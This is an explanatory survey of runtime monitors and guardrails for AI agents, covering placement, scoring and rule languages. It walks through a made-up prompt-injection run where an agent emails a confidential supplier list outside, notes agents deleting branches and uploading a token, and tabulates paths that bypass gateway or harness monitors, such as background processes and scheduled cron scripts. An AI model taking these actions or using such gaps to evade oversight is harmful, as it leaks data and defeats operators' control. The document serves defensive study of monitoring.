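# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: white-box and black-box, event-based and semantic monitoring

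## How a runtime monitor works and two ways to classify it

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of an AI agent's run, either as the agent works or soon after it finishes, and scores it for risk. A monitor that can also block an action, pause the run or call in a person is a guardrail. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls much the same thing "real-time failure detection".

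These failures are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's incident log: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster. Having a person approve every step is the obvious remedy, but it quickly becomes less effective because people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the approval prompts they get.

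### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that another program, called the harness, runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or send an email. If the model produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message and makes no further call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

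A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so another program can inspect the call first and refuse it. The loop also creates a danger, because whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, goes into the same prompt as the user's words, and the model may follow instructions from either. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as if its user had given it.

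The ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the trace of a run, and each entry in it is an event. Suppose a company gives an agent access to a shared folder and an email account. Here is the trace of one bad run:

1. User message: a request to summarise this month's supplier invoices and email the summary to the finance team.
2. Tool call: open the first invoice.
3. Tool result: an ordinary invoice.
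4. Tool call: open the second invoice.
5. Tool result: an invoice with a hidden line of text, which tells the reader to send the confidential supplier list to an outside address "for verification".
6. Tool call: open the confidential supplier list.
7. Tool result: the contents of the list.
8. Tool call: send an email to the outside address with the list attached.
9. Tool result: the mail server accepts the message.
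10. Tool call: email the invoice summary to the finance team.
11. Tool result: the mail server accepts the message.
12. Closing message to the user: the summary is with the finance team.

The closing message is true, and a user who reads only that message will think the job went well. The model may also write its reasoning before each call. Before event 6, for example, it might write that the invoice requires a check against the supplier list. This reasoning is not numbered here because many monitors never receive it.

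*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. In the invoice run, the window covers events 6 to 8. In the prompt-injection traces that Pramod and colleagues built, the median window is two messages long. Once the window closes, an alarm can only start a clean-up, and Partnership on AI lists sending communications as an irreversible action, along with financial transactions and deleting data.

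### Why a filter on single messages is not enough

A standard safeguard for chatbots is the guard model, a language model trained to label a prompt or reply safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common example. Guard models look for harmful content, and event 8, a business email with an attachment, contains none. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes such moderators as "not action-aware", because Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk will depend on the surrounding text, even though the relevant fact is that nobody can undo the erasure.

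*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice run. A user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays the right vendor the right amount. Every message looks fine, but the payment is unsafe because the user authorised only a review.

Jiao and Anderson measured this problem with pairs of traces that had identical messages and an identical final action. The traces in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, and that difference made one of them unsafe. Three guard models scored the traces, and none gave the unsafe one the higher score more often than chance. On other pairs, where one trace contained openly harmful content, the same guards ranked more than 70% correctly. The test is harsh, since training on chat does little to teach a guard to interpret tool descriptions, and it covers one narrow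 kind of unsafe tool use. But it isolates the ability to judge whether an action fits its context, which a message filter lacks.

A filter that looks for planted instructions might well catch event 5, and Anthropic runs one over tool results in Claude Code. Such a filter would not help when the user is the attacker. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. The harmful cases Pramod and colleagues used have a median of seven such requests. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that tool-using agents need checks on the state of the run, the arguments of each call and its downstream effects, as well as checks on text.

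### The four parts of a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function, to which the operator adds a threshold.

The view is the part of the trace that the monitor receives. It can be the whole trace so far, only the latest message, or a selection. For example, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's prose.

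A monitor's cadence is the set of points at which it checks the agent's activity. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses monitors that read each run once, after it ends, to support later review. Anthropic's monitor runs before an action executes, so it can block the action.

The scoring function turns the view into a number. A fixed rule gives 0 or 1, and a statistical classifier gives a probability. A model judge, which is a language model that checks the trace against a written policy, often gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A language model's scores vary between attempts, so Pramod and colleagues averaged five attempts for the models they ran themselves.

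The threshold is the score at which something happens. If C is the set of points at which the monitor looks, σₜ its score at point t and θ the threshold, then

first flag = the smallest t in C for which σₜ ≥ θ,

and if no score reaches θ the run passes unflagged. Take a monitor that inspects every tool call in the invoice run before the harness carries it out, and suppose it scores events 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as 1, 1, 5, 9 and 1. With a threshold of 7 the first flag falls on event 8, just before the list leaves the building. With a threshold of 5 it falls on event 6, which is safer, but the same setting will also stop some agents that open a confidential file for a good reason. A monitor that reads the run only after event 12 could give it a perfect 10 and the list would still be gone.

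The scoring function includes a definition of what counts as suspicious, and changing that definition can matter more than changing what the monitor sees. Pramod and colleagues gave two judges the whole conversation so far. One judge rated the combined intent of the tasks after every message, while the other rated the agent's current action and ran only after the agent's messages. On decomposition attacks, the intent judge scored 0.96 and the action judge 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On prompt injection, the intent judge fell to 0.52 while the action judge reached 0.985. One open model, Gemma 4, wrote all the completions and also served as the monitor in this comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents, but the gap on prompt injection is too large for that alone to explain.

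### Measuring accuracy

A monitor can fail by missing harm or by raising an alarm over nothing, and there is a rate for each. Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. In real use, harmful cases are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

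Some authors report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, a recall of 83%. The miss rate is less precise than the block rate because it is based on only 52 cases. With about nine misses, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The usual way of computing recall also counts a harmful run as caught if the monitor flags it at any point. The intent judge described above had a recall of 96% on decomposition attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. But at every threshold that met this false-positive limit, its first flag fell inside the harm window in at most 17% of the harmful runs. Most of the other first flags came early, often on a preparatory step, before the agent had done anything wrong.

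Both rates move with the threshold, which makes monitors awkward to compare. For that purpose researchers use AUROC (some write AUC), the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one,

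AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

Suppose a monitor scores three harmful runs 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless runs 5, 4, 2 and 1. The harmful run scores higher in ten of the twelve harmful-harmless pairs, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10.5 / 12, or 0.875. This calculation doesn't use a threshold, but an operator needs one to decide which runs to flag. If the monitor flags scores of 6 or more, it catches two of the three harmful runs with no false alarms. If it flags scores of 4 or more, it catches all three but also flags half the harmless runs.

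A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Gao trained a classifier on the internal activations of a small agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted injections, to predict whether the agent was about to obey the injected instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while a threshold for 5% false alarms depends only on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those cases outscore all the harmful ones, the classifier misses every harmful case. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and labels the result as short of support, so it is better evidence that AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed threshold can differ sharply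 than that such classifiers generally fail.

### Two distinctions

Runtime monitors can be classified by the information they receive and by what they check. A black-box monitor receives only the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. A white-box monitor also receives internal information, either the reasoning the model writes before it acts or its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each piece of text. Event-based monitoring compares recorded events with rules or learned patterns, while semantic monitoring evaluates what the behaviour means, for example whether an action serves the user's request. Both black-box and white-box monitors can use either kind of check.

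*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for black-box rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. For the invoice agent, an operator could write a rule that holds any email to an address outside the company. This rule would stop event 8 and let event 10 through. It would also hold every legitimate email to an outside accountant, and it would not catch a copy of the list placed on a public file-sharing site.

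Anthropic's monitor has the same kind of access and makes a semantic check. Simple rules allow harmless tools such as file reads, and a model judge then decides whether the user authorised each remaining action. The monitor would not see the planted text in event 5, but a request for an invoice summary followed by an email of the supplier list to a stranger should be enough for the judge to find the email unauthorised. The monitor is used in a released product, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the new default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

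Rules can also run on activations. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect 23 concepts in a model's activations as it writes each piece of text, then wrote logical rules over those concepts. The phishing rule fires when, in the same conversation, the model creates content and also either tells someone to click or hand over something or handles personal information. The rules raised almost no false alarms on harmless dialogues about related subjects, but with one model they flagged 8.8% of the ordinary conversations from a public chat dataset.

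The last combination is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the model's activations and applies no further rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts. The probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. However, probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

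| | Event-based | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | AgentSpec: a rule on tool calls | Claude Code auto mode: a model judge reads user messages and tool calls |
| **White-box** | GAVEL: a rule over concepts read from activations | Gemini probes: a classifier for harmful intent |

The work in the lower row is less directly about agents than the work in the upper row. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested on chat dialogues, and the Gemini probes screen prompts, so neither shows how well monitoring works over a long run of tool calls.

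Authors do not agree on these labels. Storf and colleagues remove the agent's written reasoning before their "black-box" monitors read a trace. Pramod and colleagues also call their monitors black-box, but the agent messages they read usually include some reasoning, which makes the monitors white-box by the stricter definition. Jiao and Anderson's probe sounds white-box because it reads a model's activations, but those activations come from a second, frozen model that reads the trace, so the probe needs no access to the agent.

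"Event-based" and "semantic" are even looser terms, and work best as names for the two ends of a range. Tools that record a computer's system calls are at the event-based end. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that such records show what a program did but cannot distinguish a benign task from a malicious one. A model judge that assesses a whole conversation is at the semantic end. AgentSpec calls itself event-based, but one of its rules can check whether an email contains sensitive information, which takes some judgement about content, and can respond by having a language model re-examine the plan. Neither label specifies where the monitor attaches. *guardscope* (2026) lists some monitors in a network gateway and others at the operating-system level.

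## Where an outside monitor can observe an agent's actions

A black-box monitor can judge only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. In the invoice run, the agent leaked the supplier list through its email tool. If it had instead written a short script to upload the list, a monitor on the email tool would have missed the upload.

### Gateway, harness and kernel

Monitors for agents usually sit in one of three places. One is a gateway, a program on the network between the harness and the tools. Many tools run on separate servers, which the harness reaches through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the operator routes calls to these servers through a gateway, the gateway can record each full request, including the tool's name, the arguments and the transport headers. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way. The record contains little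 unrelated activity because only tool traffic passes through the gateway. It leaves out the user's request to the agent unless the operator supplies that separately.

A monitor can instead attach to the harness itself, at the point where the harness has received a tool call from the model but has not yet run it. A hook there can read the tool's name, its arguments and session context, such as the turn the call belongs to. The permission modes of Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) work at this point. This record is also free of other activity on the machine, since it covers only one harness.

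The kernel is the core of the operating system. Other programs have to send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an operator attach small programs to these calls without changing the agent. The resulting record includes the type of operation, the file path or network address, and the process responsible along with its parent processes. It doesn't include the content the process read or sent, or the tool call behind the operation. On a shared machine, it also includes operations from every other running program.

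Suppose the invoice agent reaches the shared folder and the mail account through tool servers on the company network. The table compares the email in event 8 with a leak carried out by a script.

| Position | Supplier list sent with the email tool | Supplier list uploaded by a script |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Recipient, message and attachment | Nothing |
| Harness hook | Recipient, message and attachment, with the session's context | The command that starts the script |
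| Kernel | A connection to the mail tool's server | The script's process, the file it opens and the outside address |

The kernel record is nearly useless for the email, because a kernel monitor could not distinguish the leak from event 10, the legitimate message to the finance team, which connects to the same server. For the script, the kernel record is the best of the three because it includes a connection to an address that the agent had no reason to contact.

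### Fifteen paths and eight designs

*guardscope* works out this comparison systematically. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, based on how existing harnesses work. The researchers settled the list in discussion with two language models that proposed candidates of their own, so nothing guarantees that it is complete. They then compared the paths with eight designs:

- no monitor at all
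- a gateway for tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP, the web's standard protocol
- the same gateway, plus a network filter that blocks the agent's other outbound connections
- the filtered gateway, with tool servers on the agent's own machine also routed through it
- the harness's own permission system
- the permission system plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process, which is where *guardscope* places AgentSpec
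- a monitor in the kernel

The next table shows the results for the main designs. The three designs that involve the harness share a column because their entries are identical. "Yes" means the action passes a point where some policy runs, though the policy may make the wrong decision. "Blocked" means the network filter stops the action regardless of the policy, and "depends" means the answer varies with the set-up.

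| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway with filter and local tools | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper program that acts or relays | No | No | No | Yes |
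| Tool call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call to a child process through its input and output pipes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call made from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or system service | No | No | No | Depends |
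| Background process that outlives the call that started it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call, such as reading a resource | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

Five paths bypass every design short of kernel monitoring: the harness's own file and network operations, local helper programs, scheduled tasks, background processes and requests from a tool server back to the harness. For example, the harness can check the command that starts a background process, but it doesn't check what the process does later. Adding a gateway to a harness hook doesn't help, because both miss all five paths. The one definite gap in kernel monitoring is a tool function that works only in memory. A harness hook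 covers that gap, so *guardscope* recommends combining kernel monitoring with a harness hook.

A few entries are debatable. The paper's example of a harness operating on files directly is Claude Code's file reading and editing tools, and the paper acknowledges that this path includes a tool call. A harness that checks tool calls could surely check that one, even if it doesn't observe the resulting file operation. The paper also concludes that combining designs adds detail but no coverage. Yet it marks a tool call made inside another tool as "depends" for a gateway alone and "no" for a gateway plus a permission system, which is hard to reconcile. The claim about the five paths doesn't rest on that entry.

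### The comparison with kernel records

*guardscope* is also a program that tests coverage on a running system. A monitor's own log doesn't contain what the monitor missed, so *guardscope* compares that log with a separate kernel sensor's record.

The test replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, so that every run is the same. Before counting, it tries one forbidden action and continues only if the monitor refuses it and logs the refusal. It then matches each of the 15 actions to the monitor's log and the kernel record. An action that took effect without a decision in the log counts as a bypass. If the log shows a refusal, the kernel record must also show that the action never happened.

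In the runs, the HTTP gateway made decisions only on tool calls over HTTP. The network filter stopped the two direct network connections. With a permission system and a gateway together, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, which were network connections, process launches, file writes and credential reads, took effect without a check. The HTTP gateway gave identical counts with two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, which suggests that the monitor's position matters more here than the harness.

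The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls through pipes, direct network connections and the harness's own operations. The table's entries for the other 11 paths are based on analysis. The test covered one of the five paths that bypass every design below the kernel.

The kernel column needs the most caution because it shows what a kernel monitor could check, 13 paths for certain, if the operator attached it to every relevant system call. ActPlane, the kernel monitor in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no hook on the channels they used. An operator who replaces the gateway with a kernel monitor could therefore lose coverage of ordinary tool calls.

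### Coverage against content

How much the missing paths matter depends on where the harm occurs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 38 rules from real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before committing code. For each rule, a coding agent wrote three traces that broke it. One broke the rule openly in a tool call, one moved the forbidden step into a script, and one hid it in a file that looked harmless.

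Three monitors that inspect tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. All four did about equally well on the open violations, but the three tool-call monitors detected almost none of the hidden ones, because the forbidden step happened inside a subprocess. Zheng and colleagues built two-thirds of the violations around indirect routes, so the result shows the gap but not how often agents use such routes in ordinary work.

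The ActPlane paper surveyed instruction files in 64 projects and found 1,361 policies for coding agents. A kernel monitor could check only 607 of them (45%), which concerned processes, files and connections. Another 38% required reading file contents, which ActPlane doesn't do, and the remaining 17% concerned matters like reasoning or writing style.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared the two kinds of record on the same attacks. They collected 4,047 agent sessions, each with a kernel trace and an application record. The application record held the user's prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the agent's transcript, which is more than a gateway receives. Ten detectors, including statistical classifiers and language models, scored each session from one record or from both. These are the average AUROCs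 for three of the 12 attack types:

| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planted text in retrieved material alters the agent's answer | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Planted text steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The copied credentials never appear in the transcript, so the application record contains almost no trace of the theft. An attack that alters an answer appears entirely in the text, while the system calls look normal. Combining the application and system-call records gave the best average on 11 of the 12 types.

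These scores come from detectors trained on examples of the same attack types. When King and colleagues held out a whole family of attacks from training, seven of the ten detectors scored best with both records, but the highest score, 0.92, came from a language model that read only the kernel record. Every score may be too high, because a session counted as malicious only if the attack left a recognisable sign in one of the two records. Attacks that left no sign didn't count as misses.

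The study also shows that unrelated activity is manageable. An average session produced about 3,500 kernel events, compared with 12 entries in the invoice trace. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes, and attached one sensor to each container. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events came from the wrong session. This method doesn't cover agents that run inside a desktop application, or directly on a shared machine without a wrapper to isolate their processes.

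### Joining the two streams

Comparing two records still doesn't show which request led to which system call. *AgentSight* tries to link them without modifying the agent. An agent's traffic with its model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight captures the prompts and replies by attaching eBPF probes to the encryption library's functions that handle the text before encryption and after decryption. If the replies include written reasoning, AgentSight is a white-box monitor by the strict definition.

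A second set of probes records system calls from the agent's process and everything descended from it. AgentSight then links a reply to a system call by three clues:

- **Descent:** the process that made the call came from the agent.
- **Time:** the call followed within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, address or command from the reply also appears in the call.

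A second language model checks whether the actions in the joined record fit the stated goal. In one test, an agent told to build a program followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the upload as unrelated to building the program. For the invoice agent, the same method would link the model's call to the email tool with the network connection that followed, adding the recipient missing from the kernel record. The evidence consists of three case studies with no false-positive rate. They show that the method can work but give little indication of how reliable it is.

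Linking a process to an agent by time or descent fails when the harm comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a malicious script to cron, the standard Linux scheduler. Cron runs the script an hour later, after the agent has exited. The new process descends from cron, not the agent, and starts long after the time window has closed.

AgentLoupe deals with this by giving each new prompt to the model its own label, which passes to any process the agent starts, any file that process writes, and any process that later opens the file. When cron runs the script, the script's label identifies the exchange with the model that created it. The method also traced an attack in which an instruction was planted in a project file during one session and the agent followed it in a later one. However, if a labelled process writes to a widely used file, many unrelated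 programs may acquire the label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a fresh label at each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but doesn't read the traffic between the agent and the model. If the invoice agent had scheduled an upload for midnight, Agent-Warden could connect the upload to the agent, but not to the model's reply that led to it.

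### Labels that add meaning

Monitors inside the harness can work with more meaningful events than system calls. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) defines a fixed set of event types in three categories. Action events include calling a tool or requesting authorisation. Coordination events include sending a message to another agent, starting a sub-agent or passing a decision to a person. Cognitive events include starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory. The monitor can then apply rules to these events, such as requiring a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.

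Under this schema, event 8 of the invoice run is a tool call, and any decision to "verify" the supplier list beforehand could count as a new goal. A tool call has a definite form, but someone has to judge which of the model's sentences amount to a goal. The cognitive category also covers the agent's internal process, so a monitor that uses it is no longer strictly black-box.

The available labels depend on the software used to build the agent. MI9 needs an adapter for each framework to translate its events into the common vocabulary. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, exposes tool calls and some cognitive events. AutoGen, which is designed for groups of agents, exposes mainly the messages between them. If a framework doesn't expose goal changes, MI9 can't apply rules that depend on them.

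Wang and colleagues argue that most violations begin with cognitive events, but their evidence is weak. On 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations. Two alternatives lacked the cognitive labels. One, built on the commercial tracing tool LangSmith, detected 68.5%, and the other, built on OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does, detected 94.0%. The missing labels therefore can't account for most of LangSmith's shortfall. Gemini models also generated the scenarios and logs and scored the results, and the test involved no real agent.

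A schema can also record which operation led to which. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenTelemetry's "spans", which each have a start, an end, a status and a link to the operation that called them. It labels each span as an agent run, a chain of steps, a model call, a tool or a skill. The engine is for evaluating agents and doesn't block actions, but a monitor could use the same structure. In the invoice run, a flat log shows only that the agent opened the supplier list and then emailed the outside address. Spans would also link each of these calls to the model call that requested it. They wouldn't identify the line in the second invoice that caused those requests, because spans don't record which part of a prompt influenced the model.

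## Checking events against rules and learned sequences

An event-based monitor looks for patterns, which can be rules that a person wrote or sequences that a program learned from old traces. The simplest patterns concern a single event.

### Rules for one event

In AgentSpec's language, the rule that holds the invoice agent's outside emails would look like this:

```
rule @hold_outside_email
trigger SendEmail
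check !recipient_in_company
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies whenever the agent is about to send an email. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check succeeds if the recipient is outside the company, and the agent then pauses until the user confirms. The operator must supply the function behind `recipient_in_company`, perhaps a comparison with the company's mail domain. Other rules can stop the run or carry out a preset action. Both tool calls and changes in the agent's surroundings can trigger rules.

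In the AgentSpec paper, Wang and colleagues tested rules on code-running agents, household robots and self-driving cars. The rules stopped more than 90% of the risky code, every hazardous robot action and every traffic violation, and added only milliseconds of delay. The tests drew on catalogued hazards, such as 25 types of software vulnerability, and rules should do best on hazards already listed. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules, 96% of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

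### Rules with a memory

The email rule treats all outside recipients alike. A narrower rule could forbid outside email only after the agent has read a confidential file. Computer scientists often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Let c be true when the contents of a confidential file reach the agent, and let x be true when the agent tries to email someone outside the company. With G for "at every event" and O for "at this event or an earlier one", the rule is

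G (x → ¬O c).

In words, whenever the agent tries to email an outsider, it has not yet read a confidential file. The equivalent forward-looking version, G (c → G ¬x), means that once the agent has read a confidential file, it never tries to email an outsider. The backward-looking version suits a monitor better because it depends only on events that have already happened.

The monitor doesn't need to store the whole trace to apply this rule. A two-state automaton, a machine that remembers only which state it is in, is enough:

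| State | Confidential contents arrive | Attempt to email an outsider | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Move to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Stay in Exposed | Block | Allow |

In the invoice run, the automaton stays in the Clean state through event 6, when the agent has asked for the supplier list but not received it. The contents arrive in event 7, and the automaton moves to the Exposed state. Event 8 is an email to someone outside the company, so the monitor blocks it and event 9 never happens. Event 10 goes to the finance team, which is inside the company, so the monitor allows it.

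Suppose a clerk asks the agent to look up a supplier's address in the same list and email that supplier about a missing invoice number. The agent reads the list, the automaton moves to Exposed, and the monitor blocks a legitimate email. It will also block every later outside email in that run, because no event leads back to Clean. The automaton records that the agent read the list, but not whether any of the list ended up in the message.

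An operator can run many of these rules at once. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds a small automaton for each clause of a policy and runs them in parallel in the operating system's kernel. The policy is broken as soon as any automaton for forbidden behaviour reaches its "violated" state. Keeping the automata separate saves memory. Ten two-state rules have 1,024 combined states, but the monitor can record the current one in ten bits.

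### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program's execution. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, only safety properties qualify. A safety property forbids something bad, and any violation becomes final at a definite point in the run. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the standard definition. For a property P and a run σ,

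if σ violates P, then σ has a beginning u such that every possible continuation of u also violates P.

The rule on outside email is a safety property. The invoice run breaks it at event 8, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. If the monitor stops the run just before event 8, the shortened run complies with the rule.

A requirement that the agent eventually send a summary to the finance team is a liveness property, which means that something good must happen at some point. The monitor can never declare a violation during the run because the agent might still send the summary. Stopping the run would only make the failure certain. A deadline would let the monitor raise an alarm, but halting the agent then still wouldn't send the summary.

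Stopping a run also can't generally enforce a policy that compares several possible runs. Suppose the operator wants outsiders to learn nothing about the supplier list. Strictly, this means that the agent's outside emails would have been the same if the list had been different, a condition called noninterference. A monitor observes only one run with one list, so it can't check this. It can check the two-state rule, a cruder substitute that forbids all outside email after the agent reads the list. This prevents a leak by email, but also blocks the clerk's harmless message.

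Some monitors can do more than halt a run. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a hierarchy of monitors. Truncation automata can only end the run, suppression automata can drop individual actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both and also enforce some liveness properties. A harness that refuses one tool call and returns an error to the agent is using suppression. In the invoice run, halting the agent at event 8 would leave the finance team without its summary, while suppressing event 8 would let event 10 go ahead. Insertion is harder to use here, since a monitor would have to write the missing summary before sending it.

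### Policies over a graph of events

A monitor can block fewer harmless actions if it tracks which earlier events could have influenced each action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that does this. It records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the earlier event may have influenced the later one. The operator writes policies in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from known ones with if-then rules. This is the central rule in the paper's example:

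```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, and the secret label spreads the same way. These definitions are recursive, so they cover influence through any number of steps. Evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer.

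In the invoice run, event 5 is untrusted, event 7 is sensitive, and event 8 depends on both, so the rule denies the email. The clerk's request involves the sensitive list but no untrusted input, so the email to the supplier goes out.

That improvement is easily lost, however, because FORGE links each reply from the model to every message in its prompt, any of which might have influenced it. If the agent had opened one supplier invoice earlier in the conversation, the clerk's email would also count as tainted. For one agent in one long conversation, this policy therefore amounts to little more than two flags, one for untrusted input and one for secrets. The graph helps more with several agents, because an invoice that one agent reads doesn't taint another agent until a message connects them.

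Palumbo and colleagues first tried the rule on an agent that ran GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and had to summarise a document containing planted instructions. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent leaked top-secret plans in all five trials. With the rule in place, it leaked nothing and still completed the harmless task each time. That task was emailing a colleague, so these trials don't show whether the rule blocks legitimate outside email.

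A larger test on AgentDojo gives a better idea of the cost. It used GPT-4o, also an older model, on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated the whole set five times. In the figures below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence:

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
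| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A language model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, with rules on the origin of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with a block on consequential actions after untrusted input | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The policy in the last row comes from an earlier system called FIDES. Like the two-state rule, it decides what the agent may do based on what the agent has already read. It stops nearly all attacks, but the agent completes only a third of its ordinary work. The origin rules check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. They restore much of the lost work with almost no loss of security. The task completion rate is still about 21 percentage points lower than with no added protection, which many operators would find hard to accept.

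Rules can also improve an agent's work when the job consists of following rules. τ²-Bench simulates customer-service tasks with long written policies on matters such as refunds and bookings. Palumbo and colleagues translated these policies into Datalog and had FORGE explain each refusal so that the agent could try again. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The decision itself took a median of less than a millisecond.

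FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never happens, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are correct. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the policy. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but it may drop a condition, so someone has to check the translation before FORGE enforces it.

With several agents, a monitor may also have to decide before all the relevant information has arrived. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that merges code once another agent reports that the tests have passed. The rule checks that the test result is for the same version of the code and that no report of a later failure has reached the merging agent. Bollig proves that the monitor evaluates such rules correctly from the information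 available to the agent, but if a failure report is still on its way, the rule permits the merge and faulty code can get through.

### Connecting different monitors to one agent

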